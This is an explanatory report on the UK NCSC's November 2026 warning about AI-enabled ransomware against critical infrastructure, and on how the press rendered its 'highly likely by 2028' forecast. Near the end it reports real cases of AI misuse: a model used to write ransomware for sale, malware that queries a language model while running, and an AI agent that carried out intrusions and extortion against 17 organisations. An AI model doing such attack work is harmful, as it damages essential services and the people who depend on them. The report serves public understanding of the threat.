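# Richard Horne's November 2026 warning about AI-enabled ransomware and UK critical infrastructure

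## The NCSC, critical infrastructure and ransomware

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the United Kingdom's cyber defence agency and part of GCHQ, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched the NCSC's annual report on 3 November 2026 and warned that attackers can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and exploit, on a new scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years. The NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Several terms in that forecast, including "highly likely", have official or technical meanings that are narrower than their everyday ones.

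### The agency and its chief executive

The NCSC is one of three bodies that the government calls national technical authorities, each the official source of expertise on a kind of security. The NCSC covers cyber security, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) covers physical and personnel security, and a smaller body deals with eavesdropping. The NCSC publishes guidance, analyses threats and helps the victims of serious attacks. According to a 2018 NCSC brochure, in a major incident it can give technical advice, sometimes send its own responders, use GCHQ's information to identify the attacker and other victims, and coordinate the response across government. It prioritises this help according to the effect on national interests, so a small firm whose files have been locked is more likely to receive written guidance than a visit.

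The NCSC is not a regulator, so it cannot order a water company to replace an old computer or fine a hospital trust for failing to install an update. Where such powers exist, they belong to other bodies, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Victims would hesitate to ask the NCSC for help if it passed everything on to the body that might punish them. It therefore shares a victim's information only with permission, or in highly exceptional cases such as a threat to national security, and leaves regulatory reporting to the victim. In a 2023 leaflet, it told organisations that regulators often look favourably on early engagement with the NCSC, and that this may affect any financial penalty.

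Horne's warning is therefore advice. Its effect depends on whether company boards act on it and whether ministers and regulators, who do have powers, use them.

Horne took over the NCSC from an interim head in 2024. In *NCSC CEO's speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, Horne (2024) said the agency's mission was to make the UK "the safest place to live and work online". The 2026 edition of the Annual Review, the NCSC's public account of its year, is titled *The State of the Cyber Nation* and covers the agency's tenth year, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. It includes a chapter on the threat, *Understanding the threat* (NCSC, 2026), and forewords by Horne, a minister and the director of GCHQ.

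The NCSC also uses the review to report how many attacks it has dealt with. In the 2025 edition it classed 204 of 429 incidents as "nationally significant", according to a 2026 briefing by POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The phrase covers the top three categories of the NCSC's severity scale, which are "significant incident", "highly significant incident" and "national cyber emergency".

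Two other texts accompany the 2026 review and are easily confused with it. One is *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch*, which he gave as head of the agency. The other is the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (the "2028 assessment"), which projects AI-enabled threats up to 2028. The NCSC's analysts wrote it using classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. They follow the professional standards of the UK's intelligence assessment community, which include a fixed vocabulary for probability.

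### Critical national infrastructure

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is roughly the systems and services whose loss would seriously harm the country. The official definition, which the NPSA's *Contact Us* page reproduces, covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who run them. Any of these counts as critical if its loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services, taking economic and social effects into account, or could significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The essential services criterion also covers danger to life. Some sites, such as chemical plants, count as CNI mainly because they could harm people nearby.

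The government recognises 13 sectors. Margaret Read, an official at the Treasury's infrastructure unit, read out the list to a House of Lords committee in June 2026, as the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records (neither members nor witnesses had yet had the chance to correct the transcript):

- energy
- water and wastewater
- transport
- communications (data centres count as part of it)
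- food
- health
- emergency services
- finance
- government
- defence
- space
- civil nuclear
- chemicals

The UK has 13 CNI sectors, though some official pages give a slightly different list. The NPSA's page, last updated in January 2025, gives the total as 13 but lists 14, because it counts data centres separately. The confusion probably comes from a ministerial statement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024) gave data centres and cloud infrastructure CNI status, but as a sub-sector of communications.

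For each of these sectors, a lead government department decides which elements count as critical national infrastructure. A corner shop, for example, is part of the food sector but does not meet the definition. A headline about an attack on "the energy sector" may therefore refer to the grid or to a company whose loss would have little effect on anyone else.

Responsibility is spread in much the same way. Anderson (2025), in *Departmental Responsibilities*, a ministerial answer in the Lords, said that the minister heading each lead department is accountable for the approach to that sector, while the Cabinet Office sets overall policy and checks that departments are doing their part. Polly Copeman of the threat intelligence company Open Horizon told the Lords committee that private organisations own and run a lot of the infrastructure. The rules also differ between sectors. The electricity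 system operator must be able to restore 60% of regional demand within 24 hours of a shutdown and all of Great Britain's demand within five days. Telecoms companies have a legal duty to keep their networks secure and to maintain access to 999. The main cyber security rules across several sectors are a set of regulations from 2018, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reform.

### How a ransomware attack runs

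Ransomware is malicious software, or malware, that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. A typical attack takes days or weeks, and the intruders do most of their work before they lock any files.

Ransomware attackers may get in through a password that an employee typed into a fake login page, a remote-access system with weak protection, or a flaw in a machine that can be reached from the internet. From the first machine they enter, they explore the network, collect more passwords and try to gain an administrator's rights, which let them control many computers at once. Along the way, they look mainly for backups and for data whose publication would hurt the victim.

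The attackers then copy out the valuable data, disable the backups if they can reach them, and run the locking program on as many machines as possible at the same time. The program encrypts the files, scrambling them so that only the holder of a secret key can unscramble them. A note tells the victim how to pay, usually in cryptocurrency. Many gangs threaten both to withhold the key and to publish the stolen data. Some skip the encryption and only threaten to publish. A victim with good backups can restore its files without the key, but the gang can still publish the data.

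Recovery is the longest stage of a ransomware attack. The victim has to find out how the intruders got in, close that route, rebuild the affected machines and restore the data from whatever backups survive. Victims who pay the ransom still have to do this work, since the key may restore files slowly or incompletely and the intruders may still have access. A month of recovery costs a furniture company money, but when the victim is an essential service, the people who depend on it bear much of the harm. After a ransomware attack in June 2024 on Synnovis, an NHS supplier that runs pathology laboratories, hospitals and clinics postponed 10,152 appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to POST. The loss of blood tests was enough to cause this disruption, without any need for the attackers to tamper with scanners or ventilators.

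### Known flaws and unknown ones

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, distinguishes between zero-days and known vulnerabilities, and this distinction matters most for judging Horne's warning. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists, usually because the maker does not know about it. It becomes a known vulnerability once the maker issues a fix, or patch.

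A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. Other machines are, if anything, slightly more at risk on the day it is released, because attackers can learn from the patch that the flaw exists and get a strong hint about where to look. Owners then need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

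The defences and the blame differ between the two cases. The owner of a system has no patch to apply against a zero-day, and can only limit how far an intruder could get, watch for odd behaviour and keep backups out of reach. The owner can usually patch a known vulnerability, so a successful attack on one means that nobody did so in time. This failure is very common. According to Martin, the NCSC observed in the Annual Review 2026 that even hacks linked to foreign states often exploit flaws for which patches are available.

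Sometimes, though, there is no update to install, because makers stop supporting their products after some years. Any flaw discovered after that stays open for as long as the product is in use. Legacy technology is the general name for such systems, which are outdated, hard to update and at high risk of attack. POST reports that in 2024 officials classed 28% of the public sector's IT as "risky legacy". The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, has blamed the slow pace of replacement on high costs, missing skills, divided responsibilities and organisational culture. A government review in 2025 added that funding decisions tended to favour programmes with quick and predictable returns. A replacement that prevents an attack has no visible return. These findings cover public-sector IT, so they do not show how old the equipment is in privately owned power stations or waterworks.

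### Machines that control physical things

That equipment is mostly operational technology, meaning computers that control physical processes, for example by operating switches in a substation, valves in a treatment works or refrigeration in a food warehouse. Office IT handles information, so its failure cuts people off from their email and records, whereas a failure of operational technology can stop pumps or leave them running when they should not.

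The difference makes patches harder to install. An office can restart its laptops overnight, but a treatment works runs continuously, and its engineers may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before they can patch a controller. They also have to test the patch beforehand, ideally on a duplicate of the system, because an update that makes a valve respond half a second late could be more dangerous than the flaw it fixes. In some plants, the supplier or a safety assessor has approved one exact combination of hardware and software, and any change requires a new approval.

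Age makes these problems worse because operators buy industrial equipment to last for decades, far longer than its software is supported. The maker may have dropped the product or gone out of business. Newer software may not run on the old hardware, so operators must either leave the flaw or replace working machines, perhaps at hundreds of remote sites. Patches also cannot do much about design weaknesses. Engineers built many older controllers for networks with no outside connection, and these controllers carry out any well-formed command without checking who sent it.

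Operators mostly respond by putting barriers around what they cannot patch. They separate the control network from the office network, restrict who can connect to it and monitor the traffic between the two. This can work well, but remote maintenance and the demand for live data have added connections over the years, and each one is a possible route in. Ransomware can also interrupt a physical service without reaching the controllers. Control rooms commonly use ordinary desktop computers to monitor and adjust the process, and an operator who can no longer see what it is doing may shut it down as a precaution.

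### The probability yardstick

When NCSC analysts write "highly likely", they mean a set range of probabilities. The UK's intelligence assessment community shares a table, the probability yardstick, that matches seven phrases to approximate probabilities. The NCSC states in its 2025 assessment that it applies the yardstick to every assessment, judgement or prediction it makes. The ranges below come from the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

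| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 83% would suggest a precision they don't have. The gaps between the ranges are consistent with this, since nobody can defend a difference between 76% and 79%. Some of the terms can mislead a reader who does not know the table. A "realistic possibility" sounds ominous but means somewhat less likely than not. "Unlikely" is weaker than it sounds. In May 2025 the NCSC called it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks by 2027, which left a chance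 of between a quarter and a third that someone would.

The yardstick measures only how probable an event is. Analysts separately rate their confidence in the reasoning behind that estimate as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can judge an event highly likely but have low confidence in that judgement, in which case readers should expect the estimate to move as new information comes in. AI is among the most changeable subjects analysts deal with. The NCSC wrote in the same 2025 assessment that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of 55% to 75%.

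## What Horne and the NCSC said on 3 November 2026

Horne's warning and the NCSC's forecast are separate claims, but they came out on the same day and much of the press merged them. In his speech, Horne warned of a surge in cyber incidents of all kinds within months. The Annual Review forecasts a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware by 2028. This forecast uses a phrase from the probability yardstick, but nobody at the NCSC attached a probability to the surge.

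### Which text contains which claim

The NCSC released four texts: the speech, a press release, the Annual Review 2026 and the 2028 assessment. Journalists reported the speech from advance copies. Martin wrote that Horne "will say" the remarks. Reuters, in a report published by The Straits Times as *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), wrote that he was "expected to say" them later that day. The Associated Press (AP) used the past tense in a report published by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). But ABC News posted it just after midnight in London, within minutes of the Reuters report, so AP was evidently working from advance material too. All three reports quote prepared remarks, which Horne may have changed when he spoke.

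The same reports are also the main sources for the review's contents, along with The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), published the day after the launch.

| Claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months | Speech (prepared remarks) |
| AI has not invented new ways to attack, but makes old weaknesses easier to find and use | Speech (prepared remarks); the Annual Review makes a similar point in other words |
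| Organisations have done "tech on the cheap" | Speech (prepared remarks); press release |
| Leaders who fail to act will have to explain the results | Speech (prepared remarks) |
| AI-powered malware "highly likely" in a ransomware attack on CNI by 2028 | Annual Review; the press release has a looser version in its headline |
| China, Russia and other states "highly likely" to use AI routinely by 2028 | Annual Review |
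| AI "highly likely" to increase the scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Annual Review |

The forecasts in the review are probably based on the 2028 assessment. The NCSC says that its analysts' work provides "independent key judgements" for policymakers, and the forecasts look like such judgements, with an event, a date and a phrase from the yardstick. But Reuters and The Next Web both credit the ransomware forecast to the annual report, so the review is the safer text to cite.

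### Horne's argument

Horne's speech, as published by the NCSC, opens with the plot of the film *Sliding Doors*. A woman runs for a Tube train. If she catches it, she gets home early, discovers that her partner is having an affair and ends the relationship; otherwise, she takes a later train and her life goes another way. The story introduces the speech's subject, a choice between two futures.

In his prepared remarks, Horne mainly warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the yardstick, so it has no agreed range of probability. In the remarks that Martin and Reuters quote, Horne also did not specify which incidents he meant or how large a rise would count as unprecedented. The NCSC counts several things, and one count can rise without the others. According to the review's figures, as reported by The Next Web, the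 incident team received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, 337 of them needed its support, and it rated 80 as nationally significant.

The last two figures are well down on the 429 and 204 in the 2025 edition, so there is no sign of a surge already under way. The figures alone cannot show whether serious attacks became rarer or the NCSC sorted them differently. Either way, Horne was predicting a change of direction and needed a reason to expect one.

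Horne attributed the expected rise to AI, which he said lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses that organisations have "tolerated for far too long", at a scale that was once unimaginable. He said the rise would not come "because AI has invented new ways to attack us". On this account, the time and skill attackers needed to find and exploit these weaknesses protected many organisations that had done little to protect themselves. They lose that protection if AI does much of the work.

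People can hardly tolerate a flaw that nobody has found, but the argument makes sense if "tolerated" and "discovered" apply to different things. A company may knowingly accept the risk of running an unsupported server without knowing every flaw in the server's software, or which of its machines an intruder could reach from outside. AI can help an attacker find out both.

As evidence, Horne pointed to the number of vulnerabilities being fixed. According to the prepared remarks that Martin quotes, major technology providers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. (The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs a large share of the world's servers.) AP added that, in the week before the speech, governments and companies had worked on urgent updates after researchers used AI to help find two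 critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. In theory, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

All of this evidence is about finding and repairing flaws. It supports Horne's claim that AI helps people find flaws in large numbers, and the same tools are probably useful to attackers. It does not show that attackers are already exploiting more flaws, and Martin notes that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Horne's phrase "can now be discovered and exploited" therefore combines a well-supported claim about discovery with his expectation about exploitation.

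The NCSC made much the same argument in the Annual Review, writing that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" but is exposing "years of technical debt" and a failure to put even basic protections in place. Technical debt is work that an organisation puts off to save time or money, even though this creates more work later. According to AP, the NCSC also judged that attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Horne put more emphasis on the discovery of vulnerabilities, but both accounts agree that most of the danger comes from familiar methods.

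Horne then explained how the weaknesses had built up. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," his prepared remarks read. He meant that organisations keep systems running after the maker has stopped supporting them, and delay upgrades for the sake of "cost efficiency". "Collectively" spreads the blame widely, but some of the coverage narrowed it. Reuters reported him criticising "far too many organisations and supply chains", while AP wrote that the leaders of businesses and organisations had got away with it. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), applies the phrase to "UK organisations".

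The saving looks smaller beside the cost of attacks. The Next Web reports that the NCSC cited government research putting the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025. The NCSC said the attack had contributed to UK growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. These figures support spending more on security in general, but they don't show how much the cheap technology has cost, because they don't separate out the losses that newer equipment would have prevented.

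In the best-known passage of the speech, Horne planned to say that executives who fail to act will have to look investors, employees, customers and others in the eye and explain themselves "when food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on, businesses have gone under". Reuters quotes the end of the sentence, which Martin leaves out, where the executives have to explain that "we saw the warning signs, understood the risks" and still chose wrongly. The prepared wording is harsher than AP's paraphrase, in which leaders explain why the shelves are empty, because it has them admit that they knew the risks.

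The reference to empty shelves was topical because attackers had hit the refrigeration systems of several French supermarkets in October 2026. Horne used the case to show how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure. He also named other physical systems, including electricity switching and dams, and accused Russia, China and Iran of hostile cyber activity. He used food and light as examples of what leaders would have to account for if things went badly, and did not forecast a national blackout or a food shortage.

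### What he asked organisations to do

Horne asked organisations to act urgently, above all by spending money. According to AP, leaders will have to explain themselves if they fail to invest in cyber security or update old technology. In its press release, the NCSC summarised the request as a call for "urgent investment in resilience". Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, summarised the message to infrastructure operators as a call to use the available help and invest much more.

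AP lists three basic measures, which it attributes to the NCSC rather than to Horne: keeping devices up to date, limiting administrators' access to systems, and backing up important files. The NCSC devoted a chapter of the review to such basics. Its summary of the chapter, *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), calls them "still the best way to repel many of the commodity attacks we see today". Commodity attacks use widely available tools with little tailoring to the victim.

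This advice fits the diagnosis, because if AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster, familiar defences should still work, provided that organisations use them. The review's figures are consistent with this. According to The Next Web, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four established ways: through an application open to the public, phishing (messages that trick people into giving access), misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service.

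However, the basics do less to protect unsupported equipment, which was Horne's strongest complaint, because there are no updates to install. Backups and tighter access would limit the damage until the operator can replace the equipment. This is presumably why he asked for investment as well as better habits.

In an appeal that also circulated that day, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said every organisation in the UK needed to act now because cyber security had become "part of the front line defense of our nation", according to AP. The press most often quoted Horne's remarks about money and responsibility.

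In his prepared remarks, Horne also called AI potentially "one of the greatest opportunities in cyber defence". Martin reports that Horne planned to explain how the government would use it, with new funding for AI systems that look for flaws and block attacks. In the review, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" if they invest and use the technology well. Neither Reuters nor AP mentioned AI's potential benefits for defenders.

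### Whether Horne made the 2028 forecast himself

The press accounts do not show that Horne made the ransomware forecast himself. Martin, who quotes more of the prepared speech than the others, attributes it to the NCSC. Reuters attributes earlier remarks to Horne but the forecast to the NCSC's annual report, and The Next Web also places it there. All three paraphrase the forecast, and they agree that it says a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure using AI-powered malware is highly likely by 2028.

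AP is the exception. Its report opens with "Britain's cyber chief" warning that the UK will likely face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. The next sentence links that forecast to Horne's remarks about long-tolerated vulnerabilities, so the two read as a single statement by him. But AP does not directly quote Horne mentioning 2028, and it published the report before he spoke.

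The NCSC encouraged this reading by heading its press release "Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which appears to attribute the forecast to Horne. He may well have repeated it on stage, and it is reasonable to hold him to it because he leads the agency and wrote a foreword to the review. Still, the forecast is best credited to the NCSC in its Annual Review, and the warning of a surge within months to Horne.

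One sentence in the speech uses "highly likely" to describe China's intent, and it could be mistaken for the forecast. Horne planned to say that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI for operations against critical national infrastructure, and is the best placed to do it. The sentence gives no date and does not mention ransomware.

The claims in the speech and the review are not equally firm. Someone who reads them as one statement may apply the 80% to 90% probability of "highly likely" to the surge, or conclude that the NCSC expects the infrastructure attack within months, although the NCSC published neither judgement.

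### How the press rendered the forecast

Some headlines presented the forecast as a certainty. ABC News reported in its headline that the UK "will face" AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, and the NCSC's own wording, "facing", is no more cautious. The forecast leaves a 10% to 20% chance that the event will not happen. Both wordings also change the date or the event. "Within two years" runs to November 2028, whereas "by 2028" could mean by the start of that year, ten months earlier.

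The phrase "must expect", from The Straits Times' headline for the Reuters report, is easier to defend. It is a little too strong as a prediction but about right as advice, because anyone who runs an essential service should plan for something with a probability of 80% or more. Reuters seems to have meant it as advice, since it wrote in its first sentence that Britain "should be prepared".

Other outlets made the forecast weaker than it was. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) uses "likely", as does the text of the AP report, although AP's headline overstates the forecast with "will face". "Likely" is a fair summary in everyday English, but on the yardstick it means 55% to 75%, one step below the forecast. "Could" is much weaker, because it fits any event that is not impossible. Free Press Journal's *UK Warns Of AI-Powered Cyberattacks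 On Critical Infrastructure By 2028* says in its summary that the UK "could face" such attacks, and attributes the warning to Horne. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the country "could be hit", and uses "highly likely" only for the separate judgement that AI will make hostile operations larger and more efficient.

Nearly all of these versions also described a broader event than the NCSC did. The NCSC forecast a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware, but most of the headlines mention only AI attacks on infrastructure. An attack in which AI only wrote the phishing emails would fit the headlines but probably not the forecast. Every attack that fulfils the forecast would also count as an AI attack on infrastructure, so the broader event is at least as likely. "Will face" therefore exaggerates less than it first appears to, and "could"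 understates more. The Next Web kept ransomware in its headline and gave the full forecast, including "highly likely", in its first sentence. AP nearly reversed the forecast by saying that AI attacks were likely and then that these "could include" AI-powered malware for ransomware, which makes the one thing the NCSC called highly likely sound merely possible.

Press reports changed Horne's own warning in similar ways. In Martin's headline, the UK faces an "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months. The headline omits the "real prospect" that came before those words in the prepared speech, though his first sentence restores it. Woollacott describes AI-powered attacks as "coming for UK firms", most of which are not critical infrastructure. This would misstate the 2028 forecast, but it is close to the speech, in which Horne addressed organisations of every size.

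News reports also dropped or moved hedges about foreign states. The Next Web quotes the review as saying it is "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI for their geopolitical goals by 2028. Martin and AP both report without a hedge that China and Russia will. Reuters kept a hedge on China but applied it to a different claim. Its opening sentence calls China "likely the best equipped" to attack British infrastructure with AI, whereas Horne's prepared remarks state without a hedge that China is best positioned and apply "highly likely" to its intent.

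## What "highly likely by 2028" commits the NCSC to

The NCSC's forecast will come true if, by 2028, at least one ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure involves AI-powered malware. The NCSC puts the chance of this at 80% to 90%. Because the forecast is about one event with a date, it is easier to test than the agency's earlier forecasts about AI. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and in 2025 it predicted much the same for the period to 2027. To check either claim, someone would have to know how many attacks there would have been without AI. There is still plenty of room to argue about which events would count towards the new forecast.

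### What would count

The forecast would probably be fulfilled if a gang bought a stolen password, got into the office network of a regional water company and locked a few dozen laptops with ransomware that a chatbot helped to write. That would be so even if the company restored the laptops from backups within days and the water kept flowing. A hostile state that used AI to black out a city would not fulfil the forecast if it demanded no payment, because that is not ransomware.

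The forecast, as the press reported it, sets no minimum severity and may not even require the attack to succeed. The NCSC's review includes a case study of a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and EU blamed on Russia's FSB security service. According to The Next Web, the NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded, so the agency evidently uses "attack" for failed attempts too. A ransomware attack that defenders stop before it locks any files might count, although at that stage it can be hard to tell a ransomware gang from any other intruder.

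The forecast could also come true without AI determining whether the attack succeeds. Martin reports that AI-powered malware would be "used in" a ransomware attack, and The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* describes an attack "involving" it. Both wordings would cover a gang that used AI to write one small tool for copying out data and did everything else, including locking the files, with older software made without AI.

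It is harder to decide whether attacks on suppliers should count towards the forecast. In June 2026 Horne said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents in a year affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem", according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, but the November forecast mentions only the infrastructure itself. Some of the most harmful attacks have reached essential services through a supplier. The official definition of critical national infrastructure depends on harm to essential services, which is a good reason to include a supplier whose failure stops one.

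### The deadline in monthly terms

The forecast's time frame depends on how one reads "by 2028". EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) takes it to mean "before 2028", which leaves 14 months from the launch of the review. The NCSC press release says "within two years", which leaves 24 months, and including all of 2028 leaves 26.

Suppose the chance of a qualifying attack is the same every month, p. The chance of no attack in n months is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an 80% chance over 26 months, p has to be 1 − 0.2^(1/26), or about 6%. The other cases are calculated the same way.

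| Deadline | Months | Monthly chance needed for 80% | Monthly chance needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 14 | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| Two years from launch | 24 | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| End of 2028 | 26 | 6.0% | 8.5% |

The forecast implies a monthly chance of a qualifying attack almost twice as high under the earliest deadline as under the latest. If the NCSC means the end of 2028 and the monthly chance is constant, the chance of such an attack by the start of that year is only 58% to 71%. That range is "likely" on the yardstick, so the ambiguity in the date makes a difference of about one step.

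The monthly chance is unlikely to be constant. If ransomware gangs are gradually taking up AI, the chance will start lower and rise, and more of the total probability will fall in 2028. A quiet 2027 would then be weaker evidence against the forecast than the table shows.

The end of 2028 is the fairer deadline to hold the NCSC to, because its own press release allows for an attack well into that year. The difference matters less to operators of old equipment, few of whom could replace much of it by either date. When Horne also used the 2028 date in June, Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point called it "not a distant horizon but the next product cycle", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026).

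### The June forecast was about a different event

Horne gave that earlier forecast on 17 June 2026, in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. ITPro quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use "AI-Cyber capabilities" against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology in critical national infrastructure. He did not mention ransomware or any other malware in that sentence. EconoTimes reports that the government relayed the judgement to Parliament on 8 July, and treats the June and November statements as separate forecasts.

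The June and November forecasts should be read separately, because either could come true without the other. If a foreign intelligence service used AI to exploit an old flaw in a power company's network and then quietly stayed there, only the June forecast would come true. If a gang got in with a stolen password and ran AI-written ransomware, only the November forecast would. A single attack could also fulfil both, for example if a gang used AI to exploit an unpatched old server and then ran AI-written ransomware.

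The June and November forecasts give the same probability and date, so November's is not simply a stronger version of June's. Nothing in the public statements indicates that the November forecast replaces the earlier one. If each event has at least an 80% chance, the chance that both happen is at least 60%, however closely the two are connected, so the NCSC has in effect committed itself to that as well.

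The June forecast would be harder to check. In the lecture, Horne was talking largely about hostile states that establish footholds in infrastructure before a conflict. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign against mostly American infrastructure. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to its victim to get paid, but these intruders try to stay hidden, so the public might never learn that they had used AI.

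RUSI's own account changed the June forecast in two ways. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) describes attackers as "likely" to use AI against old flaws "at scale" across the infrastructure. RUSI's probability is a step lower than Horne's, and the event it describes is bigger. A single AI-assisted attack on one old system would fulfil Horne's forecast but not RUSI's version.

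### Ransomware already hits essential services

The ransomware part of the November forecast largely describes what has already happened. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In August 2022 an attack on the software supplier Advanced cut off systems used by NHS 111 helpline staff. The same month, a gang broke into the office systems of the company that owns South Staffordshire Water, but at first wrongly claimed to have hacked Thames Water. The attack did not interrupt the water supply.

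The 2024 attack on Synnovis, the pathology supplier, led to thousands of postponed appointments. In 2025 King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death. None of these attacks needed AI-powered malware.

The gangs show no sign of having lost interest. In April 2026 ransomware was still the most prevalent threat to most firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. Horne's June figures allow a rough estimate of the number of attacks on infrastructure. The NCSC linked about 75% of the 200 or so incidents to states, which leaves around 50 a year. Nobody has published how many of these were ransomware, but if one in ten were, there would be about ten ransomware attacks on infrastructure and its suppliers by the end of 2028.

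The new part of the forecast is therefore the AI element, which is a weaker claim than it seems. If there are ten such attacks, and each has the same independent chance of involving AI-powered malware, that chance has to be only 15% to 21% for the probability that at least one does to reach 80% to 90%. With 20 attacks it has to be 8% to 11%, and with five, 28% to 37%. The NCSC could be right even if most gangs were still not using AI-powered malware at the end of 2028.

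### What "AI-powered malware" could mean

How hard it is to reach even those percentages depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. In the broad sense, it covers any malware written or improved with AI's help, which may run exactly like malware a person wrote alone. In the narrow sense, it covers only malware that calls on an AI model while running, for instance to decide what to do next or to write new code.

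There are good examples of the broad kind. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal based in the UK had used its model Claude to develop ransomware, then offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. The seller seemed unable to build the hard parts without the model. In March 2026 IBM's security researchers described a ransomware attack in which the gang had kept its access to a server with a program that a language model had probably written. The program was unimpressive and could not change its own code, although its comments described it as able to. But if a gang used the same program against a British water company, the broad version of the forecast would probably come true.

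The narrow kind also exists, though mostly outside ransomware. In July 2025 Ukraine's national cyber response team reported that government bodies had been emailed malware that used an online language model to generate the commands it ran on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. Google also found the malware and said it was the first it had seen query a language model in live operations. The malware stole documents but did not lock them. In February 2026 Google described another program, which used Google's own model, Gemini, to generate the code for its next stage.

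The closest example in these reports to AI-powered ransomware in the narrow sense was an academic experiment. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known example, a program that used a language model to write scripts for searching, copying and encrypting files. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype, which they had uploaded to a public malware-scanning service during testing. The prototype shows that such ransomware is technically possible, but not that criminals want it. Ordinary ransomware already locks files quickly without a model, and a program that uses an online model needs a connection that defenders may notice and a service that may cut off its access.

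Some attacks fit neither sense well. Anthropic's August 2025 report also described a criminal who used an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it. AI did far more of the work here than in the attack IBM described. But the agent did not run on the victims' machines, and preparing malicious tools was only a small part of what it did. A strict reader could conclude that the attack involved hardly any AI-powered malware.

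The NCSC's other statements fit the broad sense better. EconoTimes reports that the parts of an attack the agency says AI could speed up include choosing targets, searching for vulnerabilities and developing malicious code. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's chapter on AI, the agency expects AI to change attackers' speed and efficiency more than their aims. Malware written faster with a chatbot fits this description. But the word "powered" suggests something more, and security companies often use the phrase in the narrow sense.

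On the broad reading, 80% to 90% seems reasonable and perhaps a little low, because criminals have the same reasons as other programmers to let a model write code. On the narrow reading, the forecast is bold, because criminals would have to adopt a technique that offers them few obvious advantages and then use it against British infrastructure by 2028.

### How an outsider could tell

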